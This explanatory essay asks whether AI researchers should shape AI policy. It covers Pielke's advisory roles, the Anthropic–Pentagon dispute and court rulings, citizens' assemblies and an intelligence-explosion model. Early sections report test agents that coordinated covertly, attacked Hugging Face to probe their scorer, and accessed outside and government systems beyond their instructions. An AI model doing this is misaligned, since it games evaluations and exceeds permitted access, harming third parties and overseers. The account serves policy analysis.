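# Should AI researchers take part in policy, or leave governance decisions to others?

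## Who counts as an AI researcher, and what taking part in policy means

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that determine how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Some of the people who build AI help shape these rules by testifying before legislatures, signing open letters, advising regulators, donating to political campaigns and sometimes refusing to let a customer use their work for a particular purpose. Some critics hold that these decisions belong to elected governments and the public. Others think that researchers overstate the dangers, or that their warnings suit the companies that employ them. The deference view is that researchers should supply facts at most and leave governance decisions to external actors, meaning those outside AI development who can make or shape binding decisions, such as legislatures, agencies,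 courts, international bodies and citizens' assemblies.

### The incidents and training pauses of 2026

The dispute is older than 2026, but the events of that summer made it much harder to put off. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra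 work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. In its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the models had run with reduced safeguards and called the episode a "warning shot".

Other companies then found similar cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in which a model had broken into the live systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case with an Anthropic model on August 4. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta and Google reported cases in August and September, Google only after the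 Wall Street Journal had made inquiries.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned runs were still on hold in August, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI later linked the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach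 the internet. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On November 30 Anthropic announced another delay, of at least six weeks, to its next model. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

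The companies chose these pauses themselves, and much of what the public knows about the incidents comes from the companies or from people they gave access to. A legislator who wanted to understand the incidents needed researchers to explain them, but also had reason to wonder what else those researchers or their employers wanted.

### Researcher, executive and company

An AI researcher is someone who does technical work on AI systems at a company, a university, a public body or a non-profit evaluator such as METR. An executive runs a company and answers to its owners. The company is a legal entity with its own money, contracts and lobbyists, and its official position may match the views of only some of its staff.

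In practice, the roles of researcher and company executive can overlap. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30, 2026 essay that proposes shared safety standards, carries the names of Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and OpenAI itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a researcher first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recounts that he started as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. His company raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before KTVU reported the essay's announcement. When he proposes a law, a reader cannot cleanly separate his knowledge as a researcher from his obligations to shareholders.

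An argument that supports one of the three may not support the others. The argument from citizenship, for example, is that scientists have the same right as anyone else to press their political views. This supports a researcher who signs a letter in her own name. A company has no vote, so its lobbying needs some other justification, perhaps that legislators should hear from those a law will affect.

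The people who ran a test know most about how the model behaved, but their knowledge does not always reach the company's leaders. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity by an agent and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of this. An executive who testified in June could therefore have been sincere but wrong about the company's own systems. Technical knowledge does not give researchers or executives expertise in law or economics. Researchers can also have considerable influence without taking part in policy. KTVU attributes OpenAI's decision in September to halt the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to safety concerns that its researchers had raised.

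The charge of self-interest applies most directly to companies and executives, and to employees who own shares. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) himself mentions accusations of hype and regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The charge applies less obviously to someone like Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. But a professor may still gain attention or grants by raising alarm.

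Evaluators are a harder case, because they can depend on a company's goodwill without being on its payroll. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could strike non-public information from their report. They add in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relations with companies, and that worry about discouraging firms from inviting outsiders in influenced judgement calls during drafting. They stand by their conclusions, and their candid disclosure gives readers some reason to trust them.

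Complaints about unaccountable power are mostly about companies and the people who run them. Amodei could delay training a model by six weeks, but signing a letter doesn't give anyone that ability.

### The forms that participation takes

"Taking part in policy" covers very different acts. The table orders them roughly from supplying information to pressing for a particular outcome or forcing one.

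| Form | An example from 2025 or 2026 | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | Wijk and colleagues reported what OpenAI's agents had done in July 2026 | Researchers |
| Setting out options | An international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio surveyed AI risks and ways to manage them in January 2025, without recommending a policy | Researchers |
| Testifying | Sam Altman answered questions from a US Senate committee in May 2025 | Executive |
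| Signing letters | Employees of AI companies signed a joint letter in July 2026 | Employees |
| Drafting rules | Amodei outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI in November 2026 | Executive |
| Lobbying | OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield AI developers from state laws | Company |
| Funding campaigns | Greg Brockman helped to finance a political fund that began work in 2025 | Executive |
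| Refusing a use | Anthropic declined in early 2026 to lift its limits on what the Pentagon could do with its models | Company |
| Resigning in public | Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and that the pace of AI development frightened him | Researcher |

The order is approximate. Testimony can be purely factual or can argue for a particular bill, and a resignation puts pressure on an employer without telling a government what to do. The last column gives only one example per form, and a university researcher can also lobby. But lobbying and campaign finance take money or access that few individual researchers have, so objections to those two forms are mostly objections to companies and the wealthy.

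A single organisation, or even a single paragraph, can combine several of these forms. Anthropic reported in an assessment of its own incidents that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, then gave the unsettled state of the science as one reason to support a coordinated slowdown in frontier development. As the technology news site The Decoder reported, METR has not only investigated but also urged AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to outside researchers, a proposal that someone who accepts its findings can still reject.

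### Pielke's four roles

The most widely used terms for these differences come from *The Honest Broker* (2007), in which the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles a scientist can take towards policy.

- The **pure scientist** publishes research and has no dealings with those who make decisions.
- The **science arbiter** answers factual questions that a decision-maker considers relevant, and does not tell the decision-maker what to prefer. naturalsciences.ch, a Swiss science portal, gives the country's Covid-19 taskforce as an example.
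- The **issue advocate** argues for one course of action over others, and so tries to narrow the choice, often to a single outcome.
- The **honest broker of policy alternatives** makes "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", in the words of Pielke's that The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* quotes, and leaves the decision-maker to reduce it again according to his or her own values.

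Pielke likes to explain the scheme with the example of a visitor who asks local people where to eat. In one talk, reported by the Maine newspaper The Working Waterfront, one local hands over the government's guide to healthy eating, which is pure science and not much help. Another names three or four places that serve lobster on the water. A third recommends McDonald's, and the visitor may wonder whether the adviser owns stock in the company. The honest broker gives the visitor a list to choose from.

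The four roles reflect two disagreements, one about democracy and one about science. According to American Scientist, Pielke names one view of democracy after James Madison, who saw politics as a contest of interest groups. On this view, scientists may use their knowledge to advance a cause, like any other advocate. He names the opposing view, that experts should clarify the options so that others can choose, after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. The disagreement about science is over whether research simply supplies facts for policy to draw on, or whether scientists have to engage with how people will use their results. A Madisonian who thinks that facts are enough will be a pure scientist, and one who thinks that scientists must engage will be an issue advocate. Someone who sides with Schattschneider will be a science arbiter if they think that facts are enough, and an honest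 broker if they think that scientists must engage.

Pielke regards all four roles as legitimate but objects to stealth issue advocacy, in which a scientist argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he suggests that experts who call themselves "science communicators" without thinking about their role are likely to become stealth advocates. Amodei's outline of a law is plainly issue advocacy, and he presents it as such. Anthropic's assessment isn't stealth advocacy either, because the company states its support for a slowdown in the same sentence that calls for one. The METR and Redwood report comes close to science arbitration, although, oddly, the investigators agreed its scope with the company under investigation rather than with a public authority.

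Pielke also doubts that one person can be a good arbiter or broker in a heated dispute. Experts differ about what the evidence shows, each has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant, so he would give these roles to groups. Groups do not fully solve the problem, because their members may still make recommendations. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI presented its first report in September 2026, and one of its members, Qinghua Lu, told Hindustan Times that existing safeguards need adapting and new ones need developing, which is a mild recommendation.

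4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, takes the doubt further. It draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that all analysis serves some constituency. On this account, an analyst can at best be a "thoughtful partisan", who admits to having a side and tries to help solve a common problem instead of narrowing the public's choice. According to the essay, Pielke himself compares the honest broker to a travel website that lists policies instead of flights. The essay's objection seems especially strong for AI, where many of the people who know the most capable systems best work for the developers or need their cooperation. Even so, laying out five options is different from arguing for one, and a legislator can see that difference without believing that anyone is neutral.

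### Who should speak, who should decide, who may refuse

Pielke's roles classify ways of giving advice, so they don't cover an engineer who refuses to work on a weapon or a company that refuses to sell to an army. They also don't settle whose decision should bind everyone else. Much of the argument about AI researchers confuses three separate questions: how to give advice, when to refuse work, and who should make binding decisions.

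Taking part in policy raises three questions: who should speak and in what role, who should decide, and who may refuse. Speaking means trying to influence a decision. Deciding means making a judgement that binds other people. Refusing means withholding one's own labour or product from a use that the law allows.

A person can answer one of these questions without committing to an answer to the others. An engineer might campaign for a law, insist that only a legislature may pass it, and claim a right to refuse any project on grounds of conscience. A defence official might welcome the engineer's testimony and agree that only a legislature may pass the law, but deny that a supplier may set conditions on how an elected government uses what it has bought. A third person might accept the deference view in full, never recommend a policy, and still resign rather than build something she thought wrong.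 Someone else might want researchers to speak freely but, distrusting governments, prefer to leave the pace of development to companies.

The events of late 2026 show that the first two questions can have different answers. OpenAI's leaders proposed standards in their November essay, but held that society must settle how far AI should exceed human abilities. In September, President Donald Trump had said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" on AI development, as Condon reported, although the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Someone who thinks that researchers may speak but governments must decide has to accept that governments will sometimes decide against the researchers.

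Refusing work is harder to distinguish from making governance decisions when a large company refuses. If an engineer declines a task, the employer can usually give it to someone else. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has more effect when it holds back because only a few others can do the same work. But its restraint doesn't bind them. In November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve its successors. Its competitors remained free to proceed during those 14 days. According to Business Standard, OpenAI wanted common industry standards so that companies that spend longer on testing and security don't lose ground to faster rivals.

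## The case for leaving decisions to governments and the public

The deference view holds that people who understand a technology shouldn't also settle how everyone else will live with it. Few who hold this view want researchers to keep quiet about what their systems can do. The physicist Edward Teller took this position in 1945, when he declined to sign a petition about the use of the atomic bomb. In the debate over AI, the view rests on three arguments: developers have no mandate, technical skill doesn't bring judgement about law or war, and voters can't remove a researcher who decides badly. A person can accept one of these arguments without the others, and they don't all apply to the same people.

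### Legitimacy

How quickly companies build frontier AI, and what they allow it to do, affects people who have never used it. According to the argument from legitimacy, such decisions need authority from the people they affect, either directly or through their representatives. Nobody gave that authority to the staff of a few companies, so they should not make these decisions.

US defence secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument about the military in February 2026, during his dispute with Anthropic over how the armed forces could use its models. He wrote that the president and the American people alone would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces his statement in full.

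The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) extends the argument to civilian life. A frontier developer trains the model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and changes the rules of use whenever it likes, and users can't take months of accumulated conversations to a competitor. The essay concludes that a world dominated by such models is authoritarian in structure, even if the people in charge mean well. This seems too strong for most of what a chatbot company does, because a customer who dislikes the rules can leave much more easily than a citizen can leave a state. The argument is stronger for those who never agreed to be involved, such as Hugging Face, which agents attacked during OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

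A company might answer that legislatures have already consented to its work by leaving it legal, as they do with most products. That argument is stronger when legislators have weighed a product's risks than when they are still trying to understand the product.

Even if this argument succeeds, it shows that governments and the public should make the decisions. It counts against researchers giving advice only if officials tend to do what researchers tell them, so that giving advice is in practice making the decision.

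### Competence

There is some evidence that prominent figures in AI influence policy. Mittelsteadt (2023) recounts in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that Sam Altman proposed a licensing system for powerful models at a Senate hearing in May 2023, and Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study the idea later that month. In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government changed its tone on AI risk after the prime minister met the heads of the leading companies. Days later it adopted a measure that Altman and the AI critic Gary Marcus had recommended to the Senate. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, concedes that nobody can measure this influence, and the timing alone doesn't prove it.

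Mittelsteadt's larger complaint is that officials ask technologists to answer questions that belong to other fields. Of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee, 22 were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. When Congress set up a task force to plan shared computing resources for AI researchers, it required all 12 leaders to be technical experts. The task force was meant to address an economic problem, whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI, but its 104-page report spent only two paragraphs on that problem while describing in detail how to run the resource. Mittelsteadt cites market research suggesting that computing costs are usually not much of a barrier. He doesn't conclude that the resource was a bad idea, and one lopsided report is weak evidence for a general rule, but it illustrates his complaint well.

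Experts sometimes pass judgement in a field where they lack competence, a mistake usually called epistemic trespassing. The term comes from a 2019 paper of that name by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C, is a standard example. A trespasser may lack the other field's evidence, its methods or both. The risk is greatest with what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which nobody can answer well from within a single field.

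Deciding whether to slow the development of frontier AI takes expertise from several fields. A computer scientist may be able to judge how hard the next model will be to control, but the effects of a slowdown on wages, rivalry with China or the chances of a treaty are for others to judge. By the same reasoning, an economist or a senator who dismisses the risk of losing control of a model is also going beyond their expertise.

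The competence argument therefore supports mixed panels more than it supports researchers staying out of policy, and Mittelsteadt roughly agrees. He wants officials to add economists, lawyers and others, but he also thinks that most government bodies have too little technical skill. In a survey he cites, 87 per cent of government leaders reported significant gaps in their agencies' AI resources.

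The argument also gives no particular reason to prefer elected politicians. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, has claimed that legislators "lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines" for AI, and would rather leave the details to an expert agency. Anyone who still wants politicians to decide has to rely on their mandate, which is the argument from legitimacy again.

Whether a researcher is speaking within her field also depends on what she claims. She is within it when she testifies that a model misidentifies objects in poor light, but probably outside it if she adds that the army should therefore adopt a particular targeting doctrine.

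### Accountability

Legitimacy concerns how someone comes to hold power, and accountability concerns what happens if they use it badly. A president who can't run for re-election is legitimate but harder to hold to account. Judges and central bankers are often unelected, but most people accept them because a legislature defines their powers and can change them.

Developers have no comparable check. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas call accountability "key to legitimacy, in politics and elsewhere", and say OpenAI's governance had no mechanisms for it. They don't trust appointed company boards to provide it, and they have little more faith in state regulation, which they describe as a sluggish bureaucracy.

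The record of AI companies' voluntary promises supports leaving these decisions to governments and the public. According to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, seven leading companies pledged at the White House in 2023 to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Most had quietly retreated from that pledge by 2025, and voters had no way to punish them.

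The argument is much weaker against an individual researcher. If she gives a legislature bad advice, voters can punish the legislators who followed it. Even for governments, though, an election comes after the mistake, so it helps little if the mistake can't be undone.

### A decision by citizens chosen by lot

Landemore accepts much of this case against the developers, but she would give the decision to a citizens' assembly rather than a government. Organisers draw the members of such an assembly by lot so that the group resembles the wider population. The members hear and question experts and advocates, then deliberate and vote. Most assemblies so far have only advised. Ireland's, for instance, had 99 citizens and recommended changing the constitution's restrictions on abortion, but voters made the decision in a 2018 referendum.

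Landemore (2023) argued in Fortune that new government agencies for AI might be part of the solution, but that people should also plan for something more ambitious, global and democratic. She returned to the idea in August 2026 in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which starts from "We Must Act Now", a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, had signed in July. Technology leaders keep announcing that "we" must decide the future of AI, and she wants that word to include the public. The title of her essay the following month, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, fairly summarizes her position.

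She also suggests using the companies' best models to ask ordinary people urgent questions about AI, because the companies already reach so many of them. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* quotes her noting that OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026, with Google's Gemini not far behind. No government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once.

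This part of the plan needs more caution than the assembly. Chatbot users aren't a random sample of the people AI affects, and a company that ran the consultation could influence the answers by how it worded the questions. An assembly might still treat the replies as evidence if someone independent ran the consultation.

A lottery has an advantage over an election in legitimacy, because nobody can buy a seat and companies can't fund members' campaigns. But its members are less accountable, because they go home when they have finished and voters can't remove them for a bad decision. Most will also know little about AI, so they will still have to learn from experts.

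Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 people from across the United States who would serve for two years and choose three "constitutions" for AI models, documents that set out how a model should behave. After three months of training, with materials from AI experts in government and industry, they would select from existing candidates, many of them from frontier developers, rather than write their own. The public would make the final choice, but researchers and companies would still influence it by writing most of the options and much of the training material.

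Others doubt that deliberation should be at the centre. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* asks why the discussion has settled on deliberation and lotteries when there are other ideas of democracy. The author accepts that many people sincerely believe in this vision, but prefers an account built on "contentious publics". On that account, a trade union that fights an AI company over jobs takes part in democracy as much as an assembly member does.

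Landemore's version of the deference view still gives researchers plenty to do. They would speak to an assembly as well as to ministers, and the assembly would also have to hear from the researchers' critics.

### Anthropic's two refusals

All three arguments came up in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The case is hard because Anthropic refused to supply something, which on the face of it isn't telling anyone else what to do.

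US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for this work had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon hadn't previously treated these limits as a security risk. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work, after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

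In autumn 2025 the department planned to put Claude on its own AI platform and asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude couldn't yet operate autonomous weapons reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

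The competence argument applies differently to these two reasons. The people who train and test a model are well placed to know that it isn't reliable enough to choose targets. Amodei made this point to the department in January 2026, when he wrote that the limits came from understanding how the models behave and not from second-guessing military expertise. But an AI company has no special standing to judge whether the law on surveillance has fallen behind, because that is a legal and political question. The company may well be right, but its opinion is that of a well-informed citizen.

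Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that neither side disputes, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers and none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree, but in the same statement he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

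On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced a supply-chain risk designation for the company, which excludes suppliers found to endanger national security from certain government work. He also forbade anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

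The department also had a more practical worry that a supplier that excluded some uses might hesitate at a bad moment during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, Hegseth's talk of a veto had some basis, at least for the two excluded uses. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

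### Altman's pledge

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Sam Altman has argued that an elected government should outrank private companies, which is roughly the argument from legitimacy. But he has also pledged to refuse mass surveillance even if it became legal.

It is hard to hold both positions in their strongest form. If a legislature passed a law allowing mass surveillance, Altman would still say no, even though an elected government's decision is supposed to outrank a company's preferences.

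One way to reconcile them is to say that the government's authority has limits, and that mass surveillance would violate the constitution whatever Congress enacted. In that case Altman is deferring to the constitution rather than to whoever holds office. But a company that refused before any court had ruled would be relying on its own reading of the constitution, much as Anthropic relied on its own view of surveillance law.

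The other reading is that OpenAI has the right to refuse to help without overriding the government's right to decide. This seems the better reading, but Anthropic could have said the same, and to a large extent Amodei did. The two companies would then agree on who should govern but differ over where to draw the line and whether to write it into a contract.

Either way, making the pledge means abandoning the claim that a supplier must provide whatever the law allows. The pledge is still compatible with a narrower version of deference, in which companies may decline work but shouldn't use contracts, threats or their importance to the state to influence decisions beyond their own product.

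### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had issued two designations under separate laws, a distinction the company stressed in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that only that court could review the designation itself, while most of the company's other claims had to start in an ordinary trial court.

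Lin ruled on August 27, largely in Anthropic's favour. The case covered Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and a designation under Section 3252, a military procurement law. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress had foreign intelligence services and similar enemies in mind, and Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also found that the department hadn't explained which milder measures it had considered, although the law requires it to determine that none were reasonably available.

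By then, the government had little technical case left. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was about trust, which the department said it had lost partly because of how Anthropic had behaved in the press.

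Lin didn't believe that officials feared sabotage. Days before the blacklisting, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. On March 4, the day the company received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later held talks with Anthropic about using its new Mythos model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, which was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. She also concluded that they had denied Anthropic a fair process. As MeriTalk noted, she left the department free to choose another supplier lawfully.

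On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Neomi Rao joined him and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The case concerned only the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose broader definition of risk covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, which carries the Associated Press report, the majority found "ample support" for the decision. Anthropic had said that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the company might design a model to refuse tasks the department thought its contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic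 does it".

They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Lin's point was that Anthropic can't reach a model already in use, while the majority was concerned with how the company designs a model before delivery, so the two positions are compatible. A commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though Lin noted that the company worked with the agency to fix the problem.

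The courts also disagreed about what the government was reacting to. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for speaking, and the First Amendment strongly protects criticism of officials. The D.C. Circuit saw a response to Anthropic's conduct. In an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court named the company's refusal as the impetus for the designation. A supplier that puts limits in a contract both expresses a view and withholds a service, and which of these the government was reacting to matters a good deal legally.

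The judges also differed on how far courts should defer to the government. In April the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but didn't think invoking national security was enough.

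Henderson thought her colleagues had misread the 2018 act. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the act doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting. Her objection is serious because a saboteur hides what the product will do, whereas Anthropic had told its customer the limits in writing. A customer who knows the limits can plan around them or buy elsewhere.

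For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November. The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, before her final ruling.

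### Whether a refusal is a policy decision

Neither court held that a company must sell its product for every lawful use. This supports a common reply to the deference view, that a refusal to sell decides nothing for anyone else. Anthropic declined to supply its model for autonomous weapons but didn't forbid them, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A government that still wants the capability can buy it elsewhere or build it. Lawfare makes the matching point that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

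An essay in Tech Policy Press describes private firms dictating the terms on which public institutions may use a critical technology as "reverse regulation". It acknowledges that conditions on use are legal and common, but argues that we should hesitate when they concern basic questions of privacy and national security.

The effect of a company's refusal depends on who else is selling. Hegseth could point to many other vendors, so Anthropic's refusal lost him only one supplier, though evidently a good one. If every frontier developer refused the same use, the government would face something much closer to a veto, even if each company had acted alone. Altman's pledge on mass surveillance is a step in that direction. The government could still compel companies under a law such as the Defense Production Act, but it would then have to defend the decision in public, which is roughly what someone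 who cares about legitimacy should want.

Vague limits make the problem worse. A Lawfare column supported Anthropic's lawsuit and called the government's action a gross abuse, but advised the company that its red lines needed refinement. If a contract forbids "mass surveillance" without defining it, someone has to interpret the term in difficult cases. When the supplier does so, it gains some of the discretion Hegseth complained about.

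### Whether the government is itself accountable

The other main reply is that people have reason to defer to a government only if it is accountable to them. Voters can't judge a surveillance programme they don't know about, and much military work is secret. An offer to respect "all lawful uses" also gives no more protection than the law does. If the law is out of date, as Anthropic claimed surveillance law was, an official can comply with it and still do something that no legislature considered.

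Lin's finding that the government's actions had discouraged others from speaking strengthens this reply. A government that punishes a supplier for public criticism makes it harder for voters to hear from people who know the technology, and accountability depends on that information. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, and made clear that they were acting in their personal capacities.

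Anthropic could challenge the government in court, and it won one of its two cases. The D.C. Circuit explained its reasons, one judge openly disagreed, and the full court can still reconsider. These are signs that the system's checks work, though they were slow and Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If each company decides for itself when a government has lost its claim to deference, it answers to nobody on that point. Usually no public body reviews a company's choice of customers, whereas a court can review a blacklisting.

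A Tech Policy Press article argues in its title that a company's red lines are no substitute for public law, and Anthropic's supporters could agree. Congress could limit domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons by statute, which would bind the department and every supplier, including those that never objected. To write such a law well, Congress would need to know what the models can and can't do reliably, and the people who build and test them have much of that knowledge.

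## The case for researchers taking part

The companies that build frontier AI hold most of the facts a legislature would need to regulate it. People who want researchers to take part in policy usually start with this point, but they rarely ask only for facts. They argue that researchers have information nobody else has, that researchers share responsibility for the danger, that the law will come too late unless someone warns early, and that governments have too few technical staff to manage alone. These arguments support rather different kinds of participation.

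### Information

Developers use a new model internally before they release it, so they learn what it can do before anyone else. Rules written without that knowledge are unlikely to achieve their purpose, so the people who have it should supply it. For example, the public learned how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face only through people with access to the company's records.

The argument becomes more pressing if companies use AI to do AI research, since a model could then help build its successors without ever reaching a customer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 28, 2026) considers where this might lead. It uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of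 Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and the academic computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The company authors signed in a personal capacity, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24 and a Greek report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper still lists affiliations beside the names, though some of these are incomplete. It lists Dawn Song only as a Berkeley professor, although she had signed an employee letter in July as a vice-president at Meta.

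The central question is whether AI research would speed up or slow down once AI systems did all of it. In the paper's model, the quality of AI software, *A*, grows at the rate *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where *E* is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* then depends on *A*^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1.

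Chan and colleagues take central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work on three areas of AI research. With average values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster in roughly a year and a half. But for two of the three areas, plausible values extend below 1, which would mean that progress slows down instead. The calculation also leaves out possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

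Outsiders can't easily narrow that range. The earlier work had to use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour. A better estimate requires data on how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and the companies keep most of that data private. Some publish related figures voluntarily. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The paper describes such reporting as incomplete and uneven.

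They ask governments to do three things:

- **Obtain visibility.** Companies would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, and some might have to accept auditors on their premises, as nuclear power plants do.
- **Develop ways to steer and constrain automated research.** Options include safety conditions for continued development, limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and the means to pause particular research work in data centres.
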